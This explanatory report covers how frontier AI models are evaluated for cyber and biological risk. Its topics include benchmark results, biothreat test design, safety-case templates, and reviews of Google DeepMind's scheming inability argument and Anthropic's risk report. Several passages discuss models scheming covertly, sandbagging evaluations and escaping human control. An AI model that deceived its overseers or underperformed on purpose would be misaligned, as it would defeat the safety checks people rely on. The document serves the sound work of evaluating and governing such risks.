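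The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could run up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often made small mistakes in commands or kept trying minor variations of a failed approach. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They did not specify what score would have changed their minds, so the framework lacks the clear threshold that Gekker and colleagues recommend.

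The model succeeded in 40% of the challenges on operational security, which includes avoiding discovery, and 30% of those on malware development, but only 11% of those on gathering information and about 6% of those on exploiting flaws. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) says that existing tests often overlook evasion and long-term access to a compromised system. A suite that covered only exploitation would have missed what this model did best. Part of the difference may come from the format, however, since the operational security challenges depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands.

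These scores are out of date. In 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in Cybench, and that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a complex simulated network.

### The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework

Evaluators in biology have far fewer real attacks to learn from. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) note in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* that, as far as they know, nobody who designs these tests has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so designers have to rely on past cases and deduction. In their framework, which so far covers only bacterial threats, experts break an attack into parts.

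It responds to three problems with earlier question sets. Many consist of unconnected questions, so a model could fail 75% of them even if the 25% it answers correctly add up to fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task. They also do not distinguish between attackers, although a small extremist group might need help to obtain any weapon at all, while a state might want help with large-scale production. Finally, they focus on biology, but many parts of an attack, such as choosing a target and avoiding the police, are not really biology.

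The framework has a hierarchy of categories, elements, tasks and queries. The nine categories, such as acquisition and production, divide into 27 elements. Ten specialists listed 117 tasks under these elements. They marked each one as essential or merely helpful, and as technical, operational or both.

To reflect attackers' different levels of ability, seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote questions that an attacker might ask while working on each task. At least three people, including one expert, wrote questions for every task, and at least five did so for the tasks where the specialists expected AI to help most. They produced 2,991 questions. The team removed those that were easy to answer without AI, merged duplicates and set aside questions about terrorism in general, leaving 1,361.

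The queries then had to become prompts that evaluators could give to a model. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts and reduced them to 1,010 by removing duplicates, checking quality and assessing whether the prompts could reveal uplift.

Because every prompt belongs to a task, evaluators can see whether a model's strengths are concentrated in one part of an attack. If new technology changes that part, they can revise only the tasks concerned. The method is weakest at imitating attackers. Graduate students may ask simpler questions than experts do, but nobody knows how closely their questions resemble those of an actual extremist. The team also criticised other tests for neglecting the non-biological side, but then set aside its own general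 questions about terrorism for possible use in other safety tests. Evaluators would have to run those tests as well to cover these questions.

*BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026), an outside assessment, calls the framework an important step towards more realistic threat scenarios, but criticises it for concentrating on individual tasks and lacking an explicit scale of how far a model's help has escalated. Outsiders can check the framework's nine categories and 27 elements, but its developers restrict the full task list to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint.

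### ABC-Bench

The prompts in the Biothreat framework ask for information. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, wanted to know whether AI agents can do the work. They set out seven principles for this kind of test. Evaluators should:

- measure abilities that could help cause serious biological harm, without revealing dangerous information;
- test models as agents, with the tools they would normally have;
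- cover a diverse range of abilities;
- match the tasks to steps on a path to harm, so that together they help to estimate whether a model could complete the whole path;
- score the results objectively and reproducibly;
- make it possible to run many tests quickly;
- include precisely specified human baselines.

ABC-Bench has three tasks, each based on a step in a possible path to a hazardous DNA sequence. In Fragment Design, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that would join to form a longer one. Screening Evasion concerns the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. In Liquid Handling Robot, the agent writes code for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. Other steps in the path have no task yet.

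For the baseline, the team recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and at least two years of Python programming. The biologists had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. The team tested each of eight models ten times on each task. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

| Task | Models' average scores | Experts' average score | Number of experts |
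|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.33 | 12 |
| Screening Evasion | 0.39 to 0.78 | 0.22 | 13 |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 0.51 to 1.00 | 0.20 | 9 |

Every model with a usable score beat the median expert. On Screening Evasion, only four models had one, because the other four refused all or nearly all of the attempts. The models also did worst on this task. It has no published protocol to follow, while the other two tasks draw on well-documented methods.

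The experts probably could have done better under other conditions. All three tasks required them to write code, and some of their errors were programming errors. A biologist would normally design DNA fragments with dedicated software or by hand. *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, published by SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, reports that people fell behind most consistently on coding. It suggests that Screening Evasion may be the more relevant measure for biosecurity. The scores show that models can match trained biologists who can program, but they don't measure how much a novice would achieve with a model's help, which limits their use for other scenarios.

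The team also checked one task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote code for a robot, while a person supplied photographs of the equipment and passed on error messages. All three attempts produced the correct DNA. The model did better than in the computer simulation, which shows that a safe proxy can understate what a model can do. The gap may have arisen because the model did not always check its own work in the simulation.

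### Choosing a proxy

All these tests are proxies, and evaluators often have to give up some realism to make them safe. Some run their agents without internet access, although real attackers have it. Gekker and colleagues explain why this is hard to fix when testing whether a model can find new flaws in software. If the flaw was in the training data, the model may remember it. If it wasn't, the model may look up a description of it online. Cutting off internet access prevents the lookup but makes the scenario less realistic.

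Evaluators can plant a new flaw, which makes the test repeatable but limits it to the attack they had in mind. They can instead let a model search for unknown flaws in real software, but then it is hard to compare models. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tries to combine the two approaches. Each model attacks a copy of a real system with the same configuration and objective, but has to find its own way in.

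In biology, many evaluators replace dangerous organisms with harmless ones in their questions. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, warn that this can mislead because public information about the two differs. There may be less published laboratory guidance on a controlled organism but more about its history as a weapon. A model trained on this material could do better or worse on questions about the dangerous organism than on questions about its substitute. The team kept the real organisms and reduced the danger by leaving correct answers out of its test set, so a computer cannot simply score a model's answers against a key. In a pilot, 15 specialists each rated about 200 to 400 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept them.

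Evaluators can also test planning instead of action. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people with access to one of two AI models wrote plans for a biological task. Graders marked the plans on 14 weighted points. Nobody did any laboratory work. The trial could not measure practical skill, access to materials or whether the plans would work.

Evaluators also have to choose between testing one step and the whole chain. Questions make it easy to cover many steps. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a study from OpenAI, used question sets that span five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. ABC-Bench covers only three steps, but the agent has to produce output that a computer can check and, in one case, a robot can run.

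Scores on separate steps cannot simply be combined into a score for the whole chain. If a model has an 80% chance of success at each of five independent steps, it has only a 33% chance of completing all five. In practice the steps are rarely independent, and an early mistake may become obvious only later. ABC-Bench scores cannot be multiplied this way because they include credit for partly correct answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.94, 0.78 and 1.00 on the three tasks, but the product, 0.73, is not its chance of completing all three.

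A test of the whole chain avoids this problem, but if a model fails at the first step, the test can't measure its ability at the later ones. The model might still be dangerous in the hands of someone who can do the first step without help. The insiders in Gekker and colleagues' example are already in the network, so an end-to-end test that begins with a break-in could miss the help they need. If the threat is an AI system that acts alone, however, the test has to measure whether the system can connect the steps and recover from its own mistakes. Gekker and colleagues recommend combining tests of separate steps with tests of the whole chain in most cases. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) described such a combination, which ranged from separate security challenges to attacks on complex simulated networks.

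## What a test result shows about danger

When a model fails a test suite, its developer would usually like to conclude that the model is safe to release. This reasoning is known as an inability argument. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines it as an attempt to prove that a model could not carry out some dangerous action, even if it were motivated to and nothing else stood in its way. The argument has five premises:

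1. The evaluators' scenarios cover the serious ways to cause harm with the model.
2. Each scenario requires certain capabilities.
3. The proxy tasks for those capabilities are no harder than the real steps.
4. The evaluators drew out the model's full ability.
5. The model failed the tasks.

If all five premises are true, the model cannot add serious risk. If any is false, the model may still be harmless, but the test results no longer show that it is. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 59% sure that all five are true.

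### The safety case template

Developers often leave some of these premises unstated. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote them out for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers use safety cases in nuclear energy, aviation and railways.

The template begins with a broad claim and breaks it down until each part is specific enough to support with evidence. Some steps divide a claim into parts, which assumes that the parts cover the whole claim, while others replace a claim about the real world with one about a test, which assumes that the test is representative. Goemans and colleagues write these assumptions in the diagram beside the steps that depend on them. The table follows one branch from the top claim down to a test result.

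| Claim | Assumption that links it to the claim above | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | | |
| It gives no unacceptable help with conventional attacks, and the developer can deal with novel ones | Every attack is either conventional or novel, which is true by definition | For novel attacks: monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan |
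| It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | The developer has chosen the right risk models | Risk modelling that outside experts have done or checked |
| It cannot get a non-expert past set scores on two suites of hacking challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them | The challenges and the pass marks reflect the real work | Experiments with people, and expert judgement |
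| It stayed below those scores in this evaluation | The evaluators made no serious errors and drew out as much ability as the risk model requires | Independent review, transcripts and records of elicitation |

Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities, but not every one. If an AI model can't help a non-expert with a basic attack, it is unlikely to be a serious concern under the other risk models. Their template also lists "defeaters", reasons the evidence might fail to support a claim.

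### Where the premises can fail

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that developers can currently justify many of these premises. They set out their objections in *Declare and Justify* (2024) and in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024).

#### Missing scenarios

Evaluators who rely on a list of scenarios need to be confident that the list includes every route an attacker would find. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be possible for misuse by people, given enough help from specialists, but much harder if the attacker is a state whose abilities are classified. They see no way to justify that confidence for an AI system that acts on its own, because it may notice routes that humans don't. They suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that people miss. A "hard"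 attack could also be easier for such a model than a basic one, in which case testing only the easiest risk models would not be enough.

Goemans and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to foresee novel attacks. They want the developer to watch for such attacks after release, revise the safety case and, if necessary, take the model offline. This is reasonable for a model that runs on a company's own servers, but it is no longer an inability argument because it depends on the developer reacting in time. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm could happen before anyone notices and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. For conventional attacks, they recommend working with national cybersecurity authorities, who may know of methods that are not public.

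#### Capabilities that harm may not require

Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm through scheming, in which a misaligned model covertly pursues its goals. The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. It concluded from proxy tests that Gemini did not have both.

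*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on a review by six outsiders, who each worked about a day a week for three months. It describes two incidents in which people caused enormous damage without any stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. In both cases, somebody had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed.

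Both incidents were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers use to define severe harm. But the CrowdStrike outage shows that a single accepted change can cause severe harm. A model trying to cause such an outage might not need exceptional stealth. Google DeepMind claimed that normal oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm, but the reviewers found that it supported this claim with a short analogy instead of worked examples or data.

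Developers can rely less on the assumption that a dangerous action requires a particular skill if they test the action itself, or something close to it. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* calls this a direct inability argument. Such tests can be expensive. For instance, a realistic test of manipulation needs human participants.

#### Proxies that are harder than the real task

Failing a proxy task suggests that a model can't do the real task only if a model that could do the real task would also pass the proxy. For example, a model might fail a test that requires writing an exploit from scratch but still help a real attacker adapt a public one. A proxy can also be unintentionally harder than the real task, as ABC-Bench's robot simulation was for o4-mini-high.

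Goemans and colleagues recommend measuring baselines for non-experts and apprentices with only internet search, although volunteers may not have a real attacker's motivation or constraints. Outsiders should also check the choice of tasks, because a company under pressure to release a model might pick tasks the model does badly on. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could justify their proxies for misuse if they understand the threats as well as the attackers do. But Barnett and Thiergart do not see how to justify proxies for an autonomous system, which might cause harm in ways that no human would use and no proxy measures.

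#### Ability that the test did not draw out

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with better elicitation. Their example is CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

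For misuse, evaluators need to draw out at least as much of a model's ability as the attackers in the scenario could, but not necessarily all of it. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training and the ability to train it further on dangerous tasks. Evaluators lose these advantages if someone steals or publishes the weights. They can probably draw out more ability than amateurs could, but perhaps not more than a state, which might train the model on its own secret collection of software flaws.

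Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds, so that a later improvement in elicitation does not immediately give attackers a dangerous capability. The GPT-4 Turbo case suggests that this safety margin may have to be large. If a developer had set the threshold at 50%, ten times the score it had measured, the model would still have exceeded it with the new scaffold.

A model might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be able to do this, and proposed further training to expose it. But this training requires examples of successful work. Barnett and Thiergart note that people can supply these for known types of software flaw, but not for methods that nobody has discovered.

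#### Results that go out of date

A test result describes one model at one time. Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below its alert threshold, any models it develops before the next regular test will also stay below the corresponding danger level. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can reliably predict how much a model must improve to get from the first warning signs to the dangerous capability. The two might even appear at the same time. More frequent tests and lower alert thresholds reduce this problem, but cannot remove it if the warning signs appear no earlier than the capability itself.

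The reviewers of the Gemini safety case are also concerned that its argument depends on the model lacking situational awareness, an ability the developer is actively working to improve because it makes a model more useful. They want the safety case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to list these assumptions, justify them and let outside experts review the justifications. They think development of a high-risk system should stop if the justifications are inadequate. Declaring the assumptions helps others find the weak ones. The outside reviewers could challenge the claim about stealth only because Google DeepMind had published it.

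Developers can also base the safety case on more than inability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks the Gemini argument into a case that relies mostly on oversight and other safeguards. It finds that many of the defeaters would invalidate an inability argument on its own but weaken the combined case less, and it argues that there is good reason to drop the inability part altogether.

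The inability argument is still useful where its premises are easiest to defend. If a model scores far below an amateur on simple tasks, even after skilled evaluators have trained it to do them, it probably wouldn't help an amateur much. The same result is much weaker evidence about the danger from a state or an autonomous system.

### Why passing is not the opposite of failing

Evaluators can use a model's failure at a necessary step of an attack to rule out a danger, but they cannot use its success at that step to show that the danger exists. If an attack has ten necessary steps, a model that can't help with one of them may leave the attacker stuck. With help on one step, the attacker still has to complete the other nine, and also needs materials, equipment and a motive.

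How much a result shows about danger also depends on the difficulty of the test. In an invented example, evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model could seriously help an amateur attacker. They give it an easy quiz that 99% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would pass. If the model fails, the probability that it is dangerous falls to about 0.6%. If it passes, the probability rises only to about 29%. Later, models improve until 95% of harmless ones pass. Hardly any model now fails, and a pass leaves the probability at about 21%, almost where it started.

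If a model passes a hard test, such as completing a realistic attack from start to finish, evaluators have good evidence that it can do serious damage in similar conditions. A failure is weaker evidence that the model is safe, since it might still help with part of the work. Evaluators who want to show that a risk is high therefore need difficult, realistic tests or trials with people, which take much longer than a quiz.

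### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in its evidence about biological risk. Its models now passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. The results of a long laboratory trial it had supported were also ambiguous, especially because more powerful models become available before such studies finish.

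When a company is unsure how dangerous a model is, what it should do depends on whether it has to show that the risk is low or that it is high. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, so in effect it had to show the risk was low before it could do without them. To persuade governments and other companies to act, it had to show the risk was high, and its case was weak because it was uncertain itself. This was one reason it rewrote the policy.

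### METR's review of the automated research argument

The same problem arose with AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers the danger that AI will automate research and development and speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power within or between countries. If the AI systems also had dangerous goals, humans could lose control. Anthropic rated this risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, because it judged that the model was not close to fully automating research in key fields. It used AI research, the field it understands best, as an early proxy for the others.

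Anthropic's own tests gave this conclusion little support. Opus 4.6 had saturated or nearly saturated most tasks in one internal suite. On another suite it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. However, it solved only about 21 of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified.

The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with better scaffolding and tools. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it did. They said it could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and lacked the context to set priorities. But their median estimate was that it had raised productivity by 100%.

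METR, an independent organisation that tests advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated R&D was very low, along with some unpublished material behind it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

METR's clearest objection to Anthropic's employee survey was that the lowest answer, "Unlikely", covered any chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous survey could not show that the chance was very low. The wording may also have encouraged low answers, since a heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five employees initially gave higher answers, and Anthropic followed up with them individually.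 METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it received only summaries of these conversations. It also doubted that staff could judge the model's potential accurately, because its own trials had shown how hard it is for people to assess AI's effect on their work.

METR had two objections that a better survey would not fix. First, AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it, for example by doing all the engineering and experiments while humans choose the direction, so ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger. Second, Anthropic gave no explicit argument that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in other fields. METR thought this claim was probably correct but wanted evidence for it.

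METR accepted the "very low" rating because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and the public had used the model for months without any credible reports that it had done so. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic without this evidence. Months of public use can reassure people about a model after its release, but that evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6.

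METR published two versions of its review in May 2026. The original covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it, and the update accounts for corrections METR expected. The update drops two objections. The first was that Anthropic had miscounted the survey, because one of the five employees never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say. The second, a minor one, was that Anthropic's report left out the word "modest" from the survey's question about "modest" improvements to scaffolding. METR's main objections and overall verdict stayed the same. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing. METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future.

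Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model, Model 2, than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a new test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic has already solved, excluding those that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, handles reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. The company also checks whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, which could happen well before AI automates all the work.

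## From test scores to estimates of harm

Quantitative risk modelling tries to estimate harm, for example in dollars of damage per year, by putting a number on every part of a risk model. Scores on capability tests such as CoBench don't measure harm themselves, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) treats them as an input to this calculation. It also argues that both scenarios and estimates are needed, because estimates alone leave parts of the risk uncovered and scenarios alone can't be used to weigh risks against costs and benefits.

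### The formula

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the harm from misuse by multiplying four factors:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attack two companies a year. To succeed, an attack must get into the network, take control of it and make the victim pay. These steps have success probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, which multiply to a 5% chance that the whole attack succeeds. The 200 attacks therefore produce ten successes a year on average. At $1 million per success, the expected harm is $10 million a year.

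If an AI model raises the probability of the hard step from 0.2 to 0.4, the expected harm doubles to $20 million. If it instead raises the probability of an easy step from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected harm rises only to $12 million. Evaluators search for bottlenecks because help with the hardest step can make the most difference. Perfect help with the hard step would multiply the expected harm by five, while perfect help with an easy step could only double it.

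The calculation multiplies the step probabilities, which is correct if each one is conditional on success at the earlier steps. Suppose half of the groups are skilled and always manage the first two steps, while the other half never manage either. Each step then has an overall success rate of 0.5, and multiplying the two rates gives 0.25. But any group that completes the first step is skilled and will also complete the second, so the actual probability of completing both is 0.5.

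A group can complete some steps in more than one way. If it has a 0.3 probability of getting in by phishing and a 0.2 probability of getting in by exploiting a software flaw, and the two are independent, its probability of getting in by at least one route is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

The four factors can also affect each other. If a better chance of success attracted 50 more groups, the expected harm in the example would rise to $30 million instead of $20 million. Murray and colleagues expect such an effect but leave it out of their calculations for simplicity.

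*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula to compare companies' thresholds. For each type of attack, it subtracts the harm without AI from the harm with it, then adds up the differences and multiplies the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher than 1 if anyone can download the weights.

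### From a benchmark task to a probability

Past attacks can provide a baseline, but they don't show what criminals will achieve with future AI models. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried to fill this gap by asking security experts what success on a benchmark would mean for a real attack.

In their scenario, a cybercrime group sends targeted phishing emails to a company in the S&P 500, installs malware on its systems and steals data or money. The study covered only one step, creating and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated that the group had a 25% chance of completing this step without AI.

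The team chose five Cybench challenges that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each one, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that challenge was the hardest its AI model could solve.

The researchers used a form of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. They chose the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which includes a discussion meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. The experts do not have to agree, and the researchers combine their final answers mathematically.

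The experts estimated that AI models available at the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For an AI model that could solve even the hardest challenges, they estimated 40% to 65%. Only seven of the twenty experts the team invited answered every question, and the team discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what it was asking. The experts had only 15 minutes per challenge, and some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the challenges came in order of increasing difficulty.

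The wide range at the top reflects a disagreement between the two groups the team had split the experts into. For the fourth challenge, the three remaining experts in one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while the two in the other both gave 33%. The first group thought many criminals have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from an AI model that could solve such problems. The second thought real malware development is much messier than an isolated puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. With everything else in the formula unchanged, the first group's figures would make the expected harm 67% to 82% higher than the second group's.

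Both groups had the same information about what the AI model could do but disagreed about what it implied for a real attack, which Murray and colleagues call the "inference gap". More challenges of the same kind would not settle the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real step, such as uplift studies. Their experts also wanted to know how well defended the company was, how much time the criminals had and how good they were at using AI. A more complete risk scenario would have answered these questions.

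### Nine attacks in six stages

In December 2025, a team led by the research organisation SaferAI applied the approach to whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe six stages:

1. Choose a representative set of risk scenarios.
2. Divide each scenario into the four factors, and the attack into steps.
3. Estimate every factor for attackers who get no real benefit from AI.
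4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmarks.
5. Estimate how each factor changes as AI models do better on the indicator.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total yearly harm.

The team counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, and selected nine scenarios. It graded the attackers on RAND's scale, which runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most capable states), and measured all harm in dollars.

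| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Phishing and fraudulent business emails |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Data theft with purchased passwords, then extortion |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Stealing login details to sell to other criminals |
| OC3 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Denial of service |
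| OC3 | Small companies | Ransomware |
| OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facilities | Sabotage |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facilities | Sabotage |
| OC5 | Government, defence and communications | Espionage |

The team drew the steps from the 14 "tactics" in the MITRE ATT&CK database, such as initial access and lateral movement, and included a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. Each step either succeeds or fails, so an attacker who gets in but trips an alarm would count the same as one who gets in unnoticed.

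The baseline came from incident data, case studies and expert review. To check whether reviewers were paying attention, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one risk model before sending it to a security expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging but limited, since the team ran the test only once, with one reviewer.

The team looked at two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and picked Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws, taken from programmes that pay people to report them, which the AI model has to find, exploit or fix. Both benchmarks have realistic tasks that the team could rank by difficulty, and AI models were still far from solving all of them. The team linked each factor to only one benchmark. Using both for the same factor, with five levels of difficulty on each, could have required 25 estimates instead of five.

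#### Human and simulated experts

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a two-round Delphi study. It covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability, which made 50 questions. For each question, they gave their best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, led a discussion between the rounds. One scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

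Broader questions allow much larger panels. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who estimated how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years. Such estimates can help compare risks, but they don't show which step of an attack an AI model would make easier.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented security specialists with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the small-company ransomware scenario, where the team could compare the two methods, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, and the human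 experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

The simulated experts sometimes estimated less harm from a more capable AI model, which makes little sense when the more capable model can do everything the other can. They also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. One AI model played all five simulated experts, which may explain their agreement and makes it weak evidence that they were right.

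#### Combining the estimates

The last stage uses Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the yearly harm. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of estimates. Drawing all the values in each round from the same expert avoids combining an optimist's estimate of the number of attackers with a pessimist's estimate of the damage per attack.

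The distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly harm, not how much harm might vary from one year to the next. A risk that causes $10 million in damage every year and one that causes $1 billion once a century have the same average, but a government might prepare for them very differently. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling rare catastrophes separately, since their method probably underestimates them.

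### What the nine risk models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The top scores then were about 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The team had kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the result does not mean that AI helps with seven in nine kinds of cyberattack.

The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs. The simulated experts thought that AI could already help research victims and write personal emails. The estimated harm fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, where the simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall was probably an artefact. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a small chance of very high values, while the simulated experts gave narrower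 and more symmetrical ranges. This can lower the average even if the best guess stays the same.

Estimated harm rose further for an AI model that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks. In the scenario of sabotage at a large infrastructure facility, for instance, according to the simulated experts, the AI of 2025 could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, but a model that could complete the benchmarks probably could.

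Which of the four factors contributed most to the increase depended on the scenario. In some, AI mainly made attacks more likely to succeed, and in others it mainly increased the number of attackers or the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor, partly because the simulated experts thought criminals would lack infrastructure or worry about getting caught. An evaluation suite that measured only the success of individual attacks would therefore miss part of the estimated harm.

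The team also looked for signs that AI would let attackers take on bigger victims. It found none for ransomware, where the number of gangs attacking small companies increased but the number attacking large ones hardly changed. The results for infrastructure were mixed.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities (the number of attackers and the damage per attack) than about probabilities. Their estimates of quantities varied especially widely when they had to imagine an AI model that could solve the hardest tasks. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Some answers were also odd. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline value, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every task.

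Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They think the results are better suited to comparisons, such as deciding which risks or defences deserve priority. But comparisons between scenarios also rely mostly on the simulated experts, so they need checking too. The team assumed that attackers could use the AI without any safeguards and that defenders would not improve, which may make the estimates too high. It also left out entirely new kinds of attack, which may make the total too low.

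### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which nodes affect which others. Each node has several possible states, each with a probability. In the criminal example, an arrow could lead from the group's skill to its chance of success at each step. If evidence changes the probability of one state, a computer can update the probabilities in the rest of the network.

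SaferAI's nine risk models are simple networks of this kind. Each step depends on the step before it and on a benchmark score. The models are good enough for estimating the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but not for estimating some other probabilities, such as the chance that an attacker who succeeds at one step will succeed at another.

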